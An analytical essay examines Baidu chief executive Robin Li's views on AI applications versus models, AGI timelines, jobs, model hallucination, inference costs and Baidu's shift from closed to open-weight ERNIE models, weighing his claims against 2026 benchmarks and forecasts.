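# Robin Li of Baidu on AGI timelines, open and closed models, and AI governance

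## Who Robin Li is, and why he puts applications before models

Robin Li (Li Yanhong, 李彦宏, born in 1968) is the co-founder, chairman and chief executive of Baidu, which runs China's dominant search engine. Baidu also develops ERNIE (Wenxin, 文心), a family of large AI models, designs AI chips and operates Apollo Go, a driverless taxi service. Li often speaks about AI and disagrees with much of what the American laboratories take for granted. He expects most of AI's value to come from the products people build on models. He doubts that the field is close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as a human across all or nearly all mental tasks. In 2024 he argued for keeping models closed, but a year later Baidu released some of its own for anyone to download. He wants regulators to follow closely behind the technology. Much of this is based on his view about products, which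 owes a lot to his career.

### From search to AI

Li took AI classes as an undergraduate in Beijing and wanted to continue with the subject when he moved to the United States for graduate school in 1991. He told Campbell (2026), in the TIME interview *Baidu’s Robin Li on China’s Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society*, that his professor had warned him he would never find a job in it. He went into search instead. 雷达财经's *李彦宏又一次先看到了未来？* (2026), an admiring Chinese business column, recounts what followed. In 1994 he joined a Dow Jones subsidiary, where he led work on a real-time financial information system for the online Wall Street Journal and developed "hyperlink analysis", a way of ranking pages by the links between them. In 1997 he moved to Infoseek, a Silicon Valley search company, and watched its share price soar and then collapse. In a book the next year, he concluded that technology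 alone does not decide who wins. He returned to China in 1999 with $1.2 million of funding and founded Baidu in January 2000.

Baidu first used AI to rank search results. Li told Campbell that around 2010 the company began applying machine learning to records of which links people clicked. In 2012 he saw that deep learning, which trains neural networks of many layers, could recognise images far more precisely than older methods, and he dates Baidu's serious investment in AI to that year. In 2013 Baidu set up the Institute of Deep Learning and started a driverless-car project. Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, later joined as chief scientist. In 2016 Li called AI the "next act" after the mobile internet, and in 2017 Qi Lu, then Baidu's chief operating officer, coined the strategy's slogan, "All in AI".

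In 2011 Baidu bet that people would reach everything on their phones through a single search box. App makers preferred to keep their users to themselves, and Alibaba and Tencent overtook Baidu, which then needed a new direction. Li concluded that his company does well only where technology decides the outcome. The profile *李彦宏，穿越“奥德赛时期* (老编聊科技, 2026) quotes the rule he gave an interviewer in 2025: if technology is decisive, try it and accept nine failures in ten, and otherwise stay out.

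Li explained why applications matter in a speech from just before the chatbot boom, which Pekingnology translated in early 2023 in *Baidu's Robin Li on Artificial Intelligence*. He described a blind person turning a scrambled Rubik's cube once a second. Without help, solving it would take 137 billion years. If someone said after each turn whether the cube was closer to finished, it would take two and a half minutes. For Li, users supply that feedback, and a developer with no product in the market has to work without it. In the same speech, he already divided AI into layers (chips, software frameworks, models and applications), with feedback running between them.

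### ERNIE Bot, and what a model costs

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains once on broad data and then uses as the base for many products. Training produces the weights, a set of numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. The developer pays the large cost of training up front. Inference, which is running the finished model on a request, costs money every time. Companies usually measure and price inference in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

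Baidu launched ERNIE Bot, a chatbot built on its own foundation model, on 16 March 2023, three and a half months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Baidu was the first Chinese company to offer such a product. Li presented the chatbot himself, showing its literary writing, business copy, mathematical reasoning, Chinese comprehension, and generation of images and other media.

Baidu and Li have not always sounded alike on how far ERNIE trailed OpenAI's models. In October 2023 the company said that ERNIE 4.0 could compete with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Li was more guarded in a September 2024 talk to staff, reproduced in Wallstreetcn's *Baidu CEO Robin Li's internal speech on the three major cognitive biases* (2024). He said that every new model is released with test scores close to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but that these scores do not prove the gap has narrowed, because developers guess what the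 tests contain and prepare for them. He did not allow his engineers to chase rankings. By late 2025 he described China as a whole as "not that far behind" on models.

Zhang reports in *‘Innovation Can't Be Planned,’ Baidu's Robin Li Says* that, despite Baidu's early start, ERNIE Bot had about 12 million monthly users by February 2025, behind ByteDance's Doubao and Moonshot AI's Kimi. This is awkward for Li, who says that applications are what count, because a chatbot is an application.

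### The case for applications

Li first made this argument loudly in 2023, when so many Chinese companies were training foundation models that a Tencent executive spoke of a "war of a hundred models". *Building AI models is an ‘enormous waste of social resources’* (Confino, 2023) reported Li's claim, at an event in Shenzhen that November, that constantly redeveloping such models wasted society's resources. He compared models to operating systems, saying that developers needed only a handful and should build millions of AI-native applications on top of them. Smartphones had followed the same pattern, he said, with Uber and Douyin (the Chinese TikTok) arriving after the phones became common and cheap.

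Baidu had released ERNIE 4.0 one month earlier and stood to gain if its rivals stopped building their own models, since Li's advice would have left it among the few suppliers. The waste may still have been real. But the comparison with operating systems is weak in one respect, because the owners of the big ones have profited greatly from applications that other people wrote.

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Li warned against the "super app trap", the mobile-era habit of counting only products with a billion daily users as successes. Liu (2024), in *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech*, reports that he favoured "super capable" applications instead. One of his examples was a language model that had cut the time needed to handle express-delivery orders from three minutes to 19 seconds. A roughly ninefold gain in speed would matter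 to a courier firm with enough orders, even though the application is not a super app.

He favoured agents for such applications. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task with some independence, choosing tools and checking its own work. In his September 2024 talk to staff, he described agents as a step between copilots, which assist a person who checks the result, and "AI workers", which would complete whole jobs alone. He liked agents because they are easy to build; people were making tens of thousands of new ones on Baidu's platform every week. Baidu could also bring customers to these agents, since hundreds of millions of people type what they want into its search box every day.

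By May 2026 Li was proposing a new metric for the industry, the number of agents active each day. 新浪AI前沿速递's *百度创始人李彦宏提出DAA新指标，为何说智能体将成AI时代新主角？* (2026) reports his forecast that the world total could pass ten billion. He meant the metric as an improvement on counting tokens, which measures expense. But it still measures activity, much like the daily user counts he had told people to stop worshipping, and an agent can be active all day without earning any money.

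Li's economic argument for putting applications first is about how the industry divides its money. He told Campbell that the industry is an unhealthy pyramid in which chip makers realise most of the value, the model layer perhaps a tenth as much, and applications even less. In November 2025, at Baidu World, the company's annual conference, he described the inverted pyramid he wants instead. 环球网's *李彦宏:AI产业结构正转变为健康的“倒金字塔* (2025) reports him saying that models should produce ten times as much value as chip makers earn, and applications a hundred times as much.

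If chips bring in 100 today, models bring in about 10 and applications less than 10. In the inverted pyramid, if chips still brought in 100, models would bring in 1,000 and applications 10,000. The application layer therefore has to grow more than a thousandfold relative to chips. Li said on stage that this shift was already under way, but he told TIME on the sidelines of the same conference that the industry was a pyramid "right now".

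Part of the argument is little more than accounting. The people who use AI products must eventually pay for the models and chips, and investors cover the difference until they do. An application is worth running if *v* > *c* + *T*/*n*, where *v* is the value of a request, *c* is its inference cost, *T* is the cost of training, and *n* is the number of requests that share that cost. Li says much the same in words, and adds that the right model for a product may be a small one or a large and expensive one. But the inequality only requires applications to bring in more than they cost. It doesn't imply a factor of a hundred, which looks more like a slogan than an estimate.

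Two objections seem to me stronger than any quarrel over ratios.

 

Applications become outdated as the models beneath them improve. Li acknowledged this in April 2025, when TMTPost's *Without Applications, AI Models and Chips Like DeepSeek are Essentially Meaningless* quoted him on developers who fear that what they build today will soon be obsolete. Baidu had a similar problem with its own models. 可 (2026), in *李彦宏，最新发声*, reports Li admitting that many Baidu engineers had taken open models and trained them further for their own departments. The results were good at first, but better foundation models then overtook them. Baidu told the departments to stop and gave the work to a central team.

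Some applications also have to wait for a better model. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, said on a panel with Li in November 2026 that one of the biggest obstacles to useful robots is that their models do not generalise, so a robot needs retraining when it moves to a new setting. Improving the model is therefore the quickest way to give Wang's customers a useful application.

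### Falling costs and the chip gap

Li's optimism about applications rests on a claim about falling prices. In Dubai in February 2025, he said that inference costs for foundation models had fallen by more than 90% in twelve months, and EqualOcean's *Robin Li Discusses Innovation at World Government Summit in Dubai* reports this as a yearly rate. If costs keep falling by 90% a year, something that costs 100 yuan will cost 10 yuan after one year and 1 yuan after two. Li compared this with Moore's law, in the version where the price of computing halves every 18 months, whereas a 90% yearly fall halves it about every three and a half months. Under Moore's law, the 100 yuan cost would still be about 40 yuan after two years.

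He added that when costs fall by some percentage, productivity rises by "that kind of percentage". For inference alone the gain is larger, since a 90% cost cut buys ten times as much output for the same money. For a whole business it is usually smaller. If inference makes up a fifth of what a service costs to run, a 90% cut in inference costs lowers the total by 18%.

A lower price per token does not guarantee a lower bill either. In November 2026, at the CEO summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum in Shenzhen, Li said that token consumption had become very large and that the price of renting computing power was rising fast (胡 and 刘, 2026, *事关AI，王兴兴、李彦宏最新发声*). This does not strictly contradict what he said in Dubai. The cost of a token is roughly a chip's hourly rent divided by the number of tokens it produces in an hour, so better software can lower that cost even while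 rents rise. But higher rents offset some of the saving, and usage can grow faster than the price falls. If the price per token drops to a tenth and a company uses twenty times as many tokens, it pays double. Agents can easily cause that sort of growth because they may call a model many times to finish one task.

Li uses the same reasoning about layers to play down China's weakness in chips, where American export controls keep the most advanced Nvidia products from Chinese buyers. He told Campbell that China was "probably two, three generations behind" in AI accelerators, but he was not very worried, because chips are the bottom layer and the value is at the top. By his estimate, Chinese developers, short of hardware and under pressure from competitors, had learned to run models at a tenth or a hundredth of the American inference cost. He also thinks China's factories are full of problems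 to solve that Americans do not know exist. He added that he would very much like to have the Nvidia chips.

This works as long as there are few applications. If they spread as Li hopes, each will need inference all day, and inference needs chips. At Baidu World in November 2026, Li said inference will be the main long-term driver of demand for AI chips, with agents behind the surge, according to 澎湃新闻's *李彦宏：推理将成AI芯片长期持续增长的主要推动力，M300芯片将于明年推出* (2026). At the APEC summit, he called the supply of computing power very tight worldwide. Efficient models can make up for a country's older chips up to a point, but the more applications succeed, the sooner the country reaches that limit. Baidu is responding with its own chip line, Kunlun. It already sells the M100 and plans to release the more powerful M300 in 2027.

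### The warnings of November 2026

In November 2024, Yicai reported Li's view that the boom in large models was not a bubble. At Baidu World on 12 November 2026, he opened with a complaint he had been hearing from company heads in finance, manufacturing and energy that their token bills kept growing while their revenue and profit did not. Some firms that had been keen to use more tokens were now capping their budgets.

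His explanation came from the history of electricity. Factories that bought electric motors but kept their old layout gained little, and the large gains came after owners redesigned the factory. Li said companies using AI have likewise adopted the new technology but kept their old structure. He calls the redesigned company an "intelligent organization", and 新华网's *李彦宏首提“组织进化三原则”，判断AI下一幕是智能组织* (2026) sets out his principles for it. Companies should organise work around tasks instead of fixed posts, and Li expects the posts that remain to converge on "builders", who make things, and "sellers", who win people's trust. Companies should also write down employees' unrecorded knowledge so that colleagues and agents can reuse it, and measure each process so that AI can run it repeatedly and improve it.

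Li offered Baidu as the example. Over the past year the number of agents active inside the company each day rose from 5,000 to 37,000, and the tasks they completed each week rose from 84,000 to more than a million. The average agent therefore went from about 17 tasks a week to about 27. The figures don't measure what the tasks were worth. The electricity story may be right, but it is hard to disprove, because if AI brings a company no profit, one can always say the company has not reorganised enough. Yang Yuanqing, the head of the computer maker Lenovo, told Li on the same stage that some executives of very large companies think it is a mistake to calculate returns this early, because nobody yet knows where the gains will appear.

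Li was less patient five days later in Shenzhen. He told the APEC audience that most companies had seen no significant rise in revenue or profit from AI, and that if this did not change, the fear of a bubble "could well become a reality" (Reuters, carried in AsiaOne's *Baidu CEO says AI investment must deliver profits to avoid bubble*, 2026). He still called AI an inevitable trend.

This is a candid thing for a seller of AI to say, though it also suits what Baidu sells. 财新网's *百度李彦宏：企业应围绕AI重新设计组织形态* (2026) says Baidu stresses how AI should remake companies because it is promoting its agents and looking for users. Baidu has also just opened a "Token Exchange", a marketplace where businesses buy access to models from many suppliers, which should do well whoever has the best model. Baidu also has its own version of the customers' complaint. AI accounted for half of its general business revenue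 in the second quarter of 2026, yet total revenue fell 4% from a year earlier because AI search was still dragging down the advertising business, according to a headline at 财新网's *李彦宏：企业要为AI重塑组织架构 百度内部也做了“激进”尝试* (2026).

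## What Li says about AGI, jobs and the reliability of models

AGI has little place in Li's plans for Baidu, but interviewers keep asking him about it. In 2024 he thought it was more than ten years away, but by late 2025 he doubted there was any such thing.

### How his view of AGI developed

Li set out his hopes for AI in *Intelligent Revolution* (智能革命), published in April 2017. The Chinese blurb on Goodreads ranks AI with any earlier technological revolution, but says that machines will now learn about people and adapt to them, whereas people used to adapt to machines. In the English edition, *Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, Li gave AI the mission to "Let Humans Know More, Do More, and Be More". The book also has a preface credited to Baidu Brain, the company's AI system. Li presented AI as a helper and partner, not as a rival or as something that would become cleverer than people.

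After Baidu launched ERNIE Bot, Li began to talk about AGI as something companies could compete over. In May 2023, seven weeks after the launch, he told staff that computing power could not guarantee a lead in AGI. According to the Chinese technology site DoNews, he said a company can buy computers but has to build its own ability to innovate.

At VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, Li said of AGI on 22 May 2024, "I think [it] is more than 10 years away", according to NBC Bay Area. He was responding to predictions he had heard of two or five years. He defined AGI as a computer that is as smart as a human, or sometimes smarter. He said the best models of the day were "far from that", and his answer to how anyone would get there was "We don't know."

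Eighteen months later he questioned the idea itself. "I'm not even convinced that there is so-called AGI," he told Campbell, meaning a single model that suits every purpose and is "better than anyone at every aspect". He said he did not think about AGI a lot. He thought Americans were treating it like the Manhattan Project. Baidu trains its models for the products it cares about, and it had built ERNIE 5.0 for search and for "digital humans", the computer-generated presenters who sell goods on live streams.

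Li's major speeches in 2026 were about other topics. In May he told developers that competition was moving from models to agents, and he called "self-evolution" a defining theme of the AI era (TechNode, 2026). At the APEC summit in November, panelists had to describe the state of AI in a word or two. Wang Xingxing of Unitree chose "most exciting", while Li chose "most urgent", referring to the need for commercial returns, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree, Baidu Founders Split AI Outlooks* (2026).

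### Far off, unknown, or the wrong goal

Li mixes three claims about AGI that could each be true without the others: that it is far off, that nobody knows how to build it, and that companies should not be aiming for it.

The lack of a known method for building AGI, which Li cited at VivaTech, is only weak support for a long wait. Developers of neural networks often get a new ability before they can explain it, so they might reach AGI without first understanding how to build it. Not knowing the method means that AGI could come sooner or later than he expects. To reach "more than 10 years", Li must also assume that AGI depends on a discovery that will take a long time to make. He may believe this, and his 2023 remark about innovation and computing power suggests he does. But he also told Campbell that a year earlier he could not have imagined AI being as powerful as it had become, which gives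 him a reason to expect AGI sooner.

The 2025 doubt does not support the 2024 forecast either, because Li had changed his definition of AGI. In Paris he said it had to be as smart as a human, but in the TIME interview he said it had to be better than everyone at everything. A model that could do any office job as well as the typical person in that job would meet the first definition but fail the second if any novelist still wrote better novels.

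The evidence so far favours Li on the narrower question of whether one model can lead in every respect. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tried recent models on tasks from its own staff's work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable on these tasks, so models with the same overall rank can be good at different things. I would not read much about AGI into this. If several models together could do nearly all mental work better than people, the economic effect would be much the same as if one model did it all.

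Whether AGI is the wrong goal depends partly on values, so no benchmark will settle it. Even an Einstein, Li told Campbell, would struggle to solve a problem he did not know existed, and China's factories are full of such problems. This is a good reason to send engineers into factories. It is a weaker reason against building a more general model, because managers could describe their problems to it, and a model that needs less retraining for each new setting would be cheaper to introduce.

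### Testing the ten-year forecast

Nobody can confirm Li's forecast before May 2034, but it will be proved wrong if AGI arrives sooner. He was right to doubt the people who predicted AGI within two years of VivaTech, the shortest forecast he was arguing against. That period ended in May 2026. Elon Musk had also said that AGI would probably arrive by 2026. Epoch found in November that none of the six models it tested met the standard it expects of its employees on any of the tasks.

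His other reason, that the best models were far from human intelligence, has held up less well. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) puts the horizon at about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours for the best public models now, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that pace held, the horizon would pass a working month (about 167 hours) in under ten months and a working year (about 2,000 hours) by late 2028, with more than five years of Li's decade remaining.

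There are good reasons not to extend the line that far. METR's tasks are largely software, the 27-hour figure comes from tasks whose answers a grader can check, and a worker who succeeds half the time can't replace a reliable one. Li's definition covers everything a human can do with their mind, including the many jobs where nobody can say exactly what a correct answer is.

Epoch's test is closer to such jobs, and its results fit Li's view better. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These look like failures of judgement, which is where one would expect the gap to show if a discovery is still missing. But Astra averaged 65% and Fable 82% against a professional standard, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data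 centre, so "far from that" is no longer a fair description.

Forecasters disagree widely about what comes next. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, moved its dates much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a harder test than Li's 2024 definition. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so the forecast depends heavily on that estimate and on whether faster research keeps producing better models.

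The researcher Ege Erdil, like Li, expects slower progress. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026 as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. Full automation is a later milestone than AGI, because machines would also have to do the physical work and companies would have to adopt them, so this forecast doesn't necessarily support Li's. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, which would make Li wrong by more than five years.

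Li could still turn out to be right, but his date looks less likely now than it did in Paris. He has stopped giving dates and has not publicly defended that one against the newer evidence.

### Why Li fears slow progress

At VivaTech, Li also said, "[My] fear is that AI technology is not improving fast enough." He said everyone was shocked by how quickly it had moved, but he found it "too slow". KrASIA's *Baidu CEO Robin Li urges faster AI development at Paris tech event* contrasts his view with those of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had warned that AI would come very fast and that "the negatives are quite profound", and Musk, who had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause.

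He had an economic reason for wanting faster progress. He said a country's output is each person's productivity multiplied by the number of people. He put France's population at about 80 million (it is nearer 68 million) and said that with generative AI or AGI the country could have the productivity of eight billion people, which on his figures is a hundredfold increase. On that reasoning, each year of delay loses an enormous amount of output, so it makes sense to fear slow progress.

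But this calculation depends on AI being as good as a human worker, which Li had just said was more than ten years off. It also counts only what is lost by waiting. How much weight to give the risks of moving fast depends on what kind of mistakes one expects. If they are like the mistakes in a search engine, a company can release the product, see what goes wrong and fix it, and going slowly mostly wastes time. If some of them could be irreversible, a few years' delay might be worthwhile. Li's remark makes sense on the first assumption. He did not treat AI as harmless, and had said in Paris the day before that companies must develop it in a socially responsible way, Yicai Global reports. But he seems to think of the dangers as things to manage along the way, and an AGI that is more than a decade away and that nobody knows how to build gives him no reason to slow down. If the shorter forecasts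 are right, he can't use AGI's distance to justify moving fast.

Some of his impatience was probably commercial. In the same talk he complained that no AI application had yet reached 100 million daily users. *Baidu CEO talks AI at 2024 VivaTech* (Fan, 2024) quotes him as less interested in when GPT-5 would come out than in which applications could use existing models. He reconciled this with his view that the technology is improving too slowly by arguing that demand from applications pushes the models to improve.

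### Jobs

Li has been making forecasts about work for almost as long as he has about AI. In *Shaping a smart world*, Xing (2017) reviewed Li's 2017 book alongside one by the investor Kai-Fu Lee and found that they gave similar accounts. Lee expected simple jobs to disappear, new ones to appear and unemployment to be milder than many feared. In May 2023 Li was still saying that AI would not reduce the number of job opportunities.

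He also expected prompt writing, which means wording instructions so that a model does what the user wants, to become a mass occupation. This forecast does not depend on AGI, and AGI would probably make it wrong, because a model as capable as a human colleague could work out what a vague request meant, or ask. Even without AGI, prompt specialists have less to do as models get better at understanding ordinary instructions.

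In March 2024 Li went further, saying that programming would cease to exist as a profession because everyone would have a programmer's abilities, and that only two programming languages would be left, English and Chinese. This prediction doesn't depend on AGI either, only on models that write software well, and METR's results suggest he had the direction right. But he gave no date, so the prediction can't be proved wrong. And if a model fails at half of its longest tasks, somebody still has to notice the failures, which is hard to do without understanding software.

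Li made his best-known forecast about jobs at a Harvard Business Review conference in October 2024, and news sites report it differently. The Register reported that it would take another 10 to 30 years before AI displaced human jobs, and Slashdot's *AI 'Bubble' Will Burst 99% of Players, Says Baidu CEO* repeated this. The Ukrainian technology site Mezha reported that AI will need 10 to 30 years before it can replace people in the workplace. TechSpot wrote that the shift in employment may happen "over the next 10 to 30 years", which could mean it starts immediately. Tech.co's *Baidu CEO Says AI Bubble Will Burst* applies the same range to AI becoming smarter than humans, with job losses as a result.

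Only the last version, Tech.co's, makes the jobs forecast depend on AGI. Tech.co drew on The Register and mentions Li's VivaTech talk in the same sentence, so its writer may have combined the forecast with the talk. Every version paraphrases the number of years and quotes directly only his advice that companies, governments and ordinary people "all need to prepare for that kind of paradigm shift". The safest reading is The Register's, that widespread job displacement will come no earlier than about 2034.

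By November 2025 Li was less relaxed about the years before then. He told Campbell that new technology would create more jobs in the long run, but that AI's productivity gains would put "downward pressure" on employment in the near term. This pressure would not require AGI. If AI lets each worker produce 25% more and customers buy no more than before, the company needs 20% fewer workers. Jobs are safe only if sales grow too, and a year later Li said that most companies had seen no significant rise in revenue from AI.

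Li gave data labelling, in which people tag images and text to train models, as his example of new work. Baidu has helped many Chinese cities set up labelling centres that hire thousands of people. That is a small number compared with China's workforce, and AI tends to take over repetitive work like tagging.

At Baidu World in November 2026, Li and Yang Yuanqing of Lenovo discussed which jobs would be hard to replace. Yang named meeting customers in person, and Li agreed that emotional ties between people still matter, according to a Yicai report on the Chinese portal china.com. Five days later, in Shenzhen, Li suggested that one employee might take on several roles. A company organised this way will need fewer people unless it grows.

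### Whether hallucination was solved

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Models hallucinate because they generate likely-sounding text, which they can do whether or not they have learned the relevant fact. At the October 2024 conference, Li said the problem had "pretty much been solved" over the previous 18 months, and that with a chatbot built on a frontier model "you can basically trust the answer".

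Baidu's remedy was retrieval. When a user asks a question, the system searches for relevant documents and adds passages from them to the question. The model then writes its answer using those passages instead of relying on what it learned in training. As a search company, Baidu is well placed to do this. It extended the method to images with a system called iRAG, and Xinmin Weekly (2025) describes the aim as turning AI from something that talks nonsense with a straight face into something people can use and trust.

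Retrieval helps most when the model lacks a fact and the search finds it, and less when the search returns a bad page or nothing. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* counts both contradicting the facts and departing from the context as hallucination. A model given the right document can still make the second mistake by misreporting its contents. Li himself complained a few months later about errors in the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese rival.

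Two years after his claim, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis still found large differences between the best models. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions and allows the model to decline. The "hallucination rate" is

*H* = *W* / (*W* + *D*),

where *W* is the number of wrong answers and *D* the number of questions the model declines. Correct answers do not enter into it. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the firm gave GPT-6.2 Astra a rate of 59% at maximum effort. The October results, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

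The first figure means that when Astra did not answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time instead of declining. It does not mean that 59% of its answers are false. A model that answers 90 questions out of 100 correctly, guesses wrongly on five and declines five has a hallucination rate of 50%, but only about 5% of the answers it gives are false. Another model that gets 40 right, guesses wrongly on six and declines 54 has a rate of 10%, but 13% of its answers are false. To judge how often a model's answers are false, a user also needs to know its accuracy.

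Li told people they could basically trust a chatbot's answer, but they can't if a leading model guesses on more than half of the questions it cannot get right, because a confident guess looks just like a fact. Li could fairly reply that a chatbot with a good search engine will run out of knowledge less often than these tests suggest. Argon's 4% shows that a developer can greatly reduce the guessing. Some developers have come close to the reliability Li described in October 2024, but others have not.

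## The case for closed models in 2024 and the release of ERNIE in 2025

Li's ten-year forecast for AGI runs until 2034, but his forecast about open models was out of date within a year. Throughout 2024 he told staff and conference audiences that businesses should choose closed models, which stay with their developer and which others use through the developer's service. On 30 June 2025 Baidu released ten of its own models as open-weight models. Anyone can download and run the trained weights of such a model, usually without getting the training data.

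### The argument of 2024

Li did not object to open-source software, and in 2016 Baidu opened the code of PaddlePaddle, its framework for building and training neural networks. But he argued that model weights differ from code. A programmer who finds a fault in Linux can read the faulty line, rewrite it and send the correction back, so that everybody's copy improves. A model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them why it gets an answer wrong. Liu (2024), in *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu’s Li Says*, reports that he made this case to staff on 11 April 2024, using Llama, Meta's family of open models, as his example. Meta invited outsiders to contribute data and code but remained the main developer, so Li did not count Llama as a joint product.

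He developed the point in a speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that July, covered by 新浪科技's *Li Yanhong* (2024). He argued that a company that downloads a model doesn't know what data went into it or in what proportions, and still has to train it further for its own purposes. The result is a standalone copy that doesn't benefit from the developer's later improvements to the original.

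Li was right that nobody improves a model the way programmers improve Linux, but developers can still build on each other's work. Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash uses Multi-head Latent Attention and a form of sparse attention, two methods that reduce the memory and computation needed to process long texts. Both came from DeepSeek, which published them along with its open models, and Baidu did not have to contribute anything in return.

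Li also thought a developer had to keep its models closed to make money. "Only by making money can we attract computational resources and talent," he told staff in April, according to TechNode. Making money from open models is a real problem for a start-up with nothing else to sell, but less of one for a company with another source of income. Meta paid for Llama with advertising revenue, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Baidu had its search business.

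In July he added that an open model is weaker than a closed one of the same size and needs more parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) to match it, which makes it slower and more expensive to run. His evidence was Baidu's work on generating novels, where quality rose greatly as the company moved from an open model to a lightweight one and then to ERNIE 4.0, but those models differed in several ways, including size. Publishing a model's weights doesn't change its ability. If closed models are better at a given size, it must be because their developers spend more on them or hold back their best work, so this claim depends on the one about money.

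Li favored closed models for all business uses but made exceptions for research and teaching, where people need to look inside a model to learn how it works. At Baidu's developer conference in Shenzhen in April 2024, he said that open models would fall further and further behind.

### What it costs to run a private copy

Li's best argument for closed models was that they leave fewer chips idle. In his September talk to staff, which Wallstreetcn reproduced, he said closed models should be called "commercial models", because many customers share the research costs and the chips. Baidu kept utilization of the chips that ran ERNIE above 90%. A company that downloads an open model has to find its own chips and may leave them idle most of the day.

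The hardware cost of a token is

*c* = *H* / (*R* × *u*),

where *H* is the hourly cost of the hardware, *R* is the number of tokens it can produce in an hour at full load, and *u* is utilisation, the share of that capacity in use. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a server costs 200 yuan an hour and can produce 100 million tokens in that time. At 90% utilisation a million tokens cost about 2.2 yuan. At 10% they cost 20 yuan, nine times as much, on the same machine with the same model.

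The private copy can still be cheaper, because a customer of a closed model pays the developer's price, not the developer's costs. If the developer charges 8 yuan per million tokens, the company in this example saves money by running its own server if it keeps that server more than 25% busy. An insurer that processes claims overnight might do so, but a small firm with a chatbot on its website probably wouldn't.

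Baidu's prices suggest how much utilisation matters. According to 雷峰网's *低调追赶的文心，一口气打出了快、省、开源三张牌* (2026), Baidu charges 8 yuan per million output tokens for ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview at busy times and 4 yuan at quiet times, before a temporary discount. Presumably it would rather sell the quiet hours at a lower price than leave the chips idle. The article also describes an automated research system at Baidu that raised throughput in one inference setting by 33.7%. This increases *R* in the formula and cuts the cost of a token by about a quarter.

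A larger model doesn't have to be much slower, either. ERNIE 5.5 Flash is a "mixture of experts", a model made of many small networks, only a few of which process each token. It uses 14 billion of its 280 billion parameters, or 5%, for each token. The hardware has to hold all 280 billion in memory, but the amount of computation depends mostly on the 14 billion. An open developer can therefore add parameters to catch up with a closed rival without increasing the computation per token in proportion.

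The bigger flaw in Li's argument is that customers can share an open model too. A cloud company can download one, run it on its own chips and sell access to thousands of businesses. It then has the same *H*, *R* and *u* as a closed developer would have with that model, and since any other cloud company can do the same, competition holds the price down. Li compared a shared closed model with an unshared open one, but the comparison that mattered to most customers was between shared services of both kinds.

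Baidu itself became one of these hosts in February 2025, when its Qianfan cloud platform started selling access to DeepSeek's models. Qianfan's revenue from outside customers' token use grew by 1,159% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to 第一财经's *百度集团：第三季度收入308亿元，净利润14亿元* (2026). Qianfan also sells Baidu's own models, so open models can't account for all of the growth, and the starting figure may have been small.

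The Token Exchange, Baidu's marketplace for access to models, had more than 100 suppliers within a month of opening and was handling over 700 billion tokens a day. In September 2024 Li had said that ERNIE produced over a trillion tokens a day and asked how many an open model was producing. When he introduced the exchange in November 2026, he complained that the same model was sold at very different prices, by all sorts of sources and with uneven quality, and that buyers were afraid to use it. 新华网 reports that Baidu compares a model's "fingerprint" and tests its performance to check what a supplier is really selling. Buyers' uncertainty about what they are getting is a better argument for closed models than the one about idle chips, because someone who buys from the developer at least knows who is running the model.

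### DeepSeek and the change of course

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, on 20 January 2025. It came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model of the time on mathematics and programming tests, and anyone could download its weights and use them commercially. Within a week DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Neither the strength of this open model nor the popularity of the chatbot fitted Li's account.

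Li changed his position within weeks. In Dubai on 11 February, he said that open models spread the technology faster because people try them out of curiosity. On 13 February Baidu announced that ERNIE Bot would be free from 1 April. It had been charging 59.9 yuan a month for the version with its best model. On 14 February it promised to open the coming ERNIE 4.5 models from 30 June. Li told investors on the 18 February earnings call that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek how much opening the best models helps adoption. Baidu launched ERNIE 4.5 on 16 March and made ERNIE Bot free the same day, two weeks early.

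At Baidu Create, the company's developer conference, on 25 April, Li said that DeepSeek's model handled only text, hallucinated too much, and was slower and more expensive than most Chinese alternatives. He also launched ERNIE 4.5 Turbo, which cost 0.8 yuan per million input tokens, 80% less than ERNIE 4.5 and 40% of the price of DeepSeek's V3. His complaint about text was fair, since R1 and V3 could not process images or sound. But his criticisms concerned one company's models, and he could hardly blame their faults on openness when Baidu was two months from opening its own models.

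The ten models Baidu released on 30 June ranged from one with 0.3 billion parameters, small enough for a phone, to one with 424 billion that could interpret images as well as text. TechNode (2025) reports that Baidu trained them with PaddlePaddle and licensed them under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell them.

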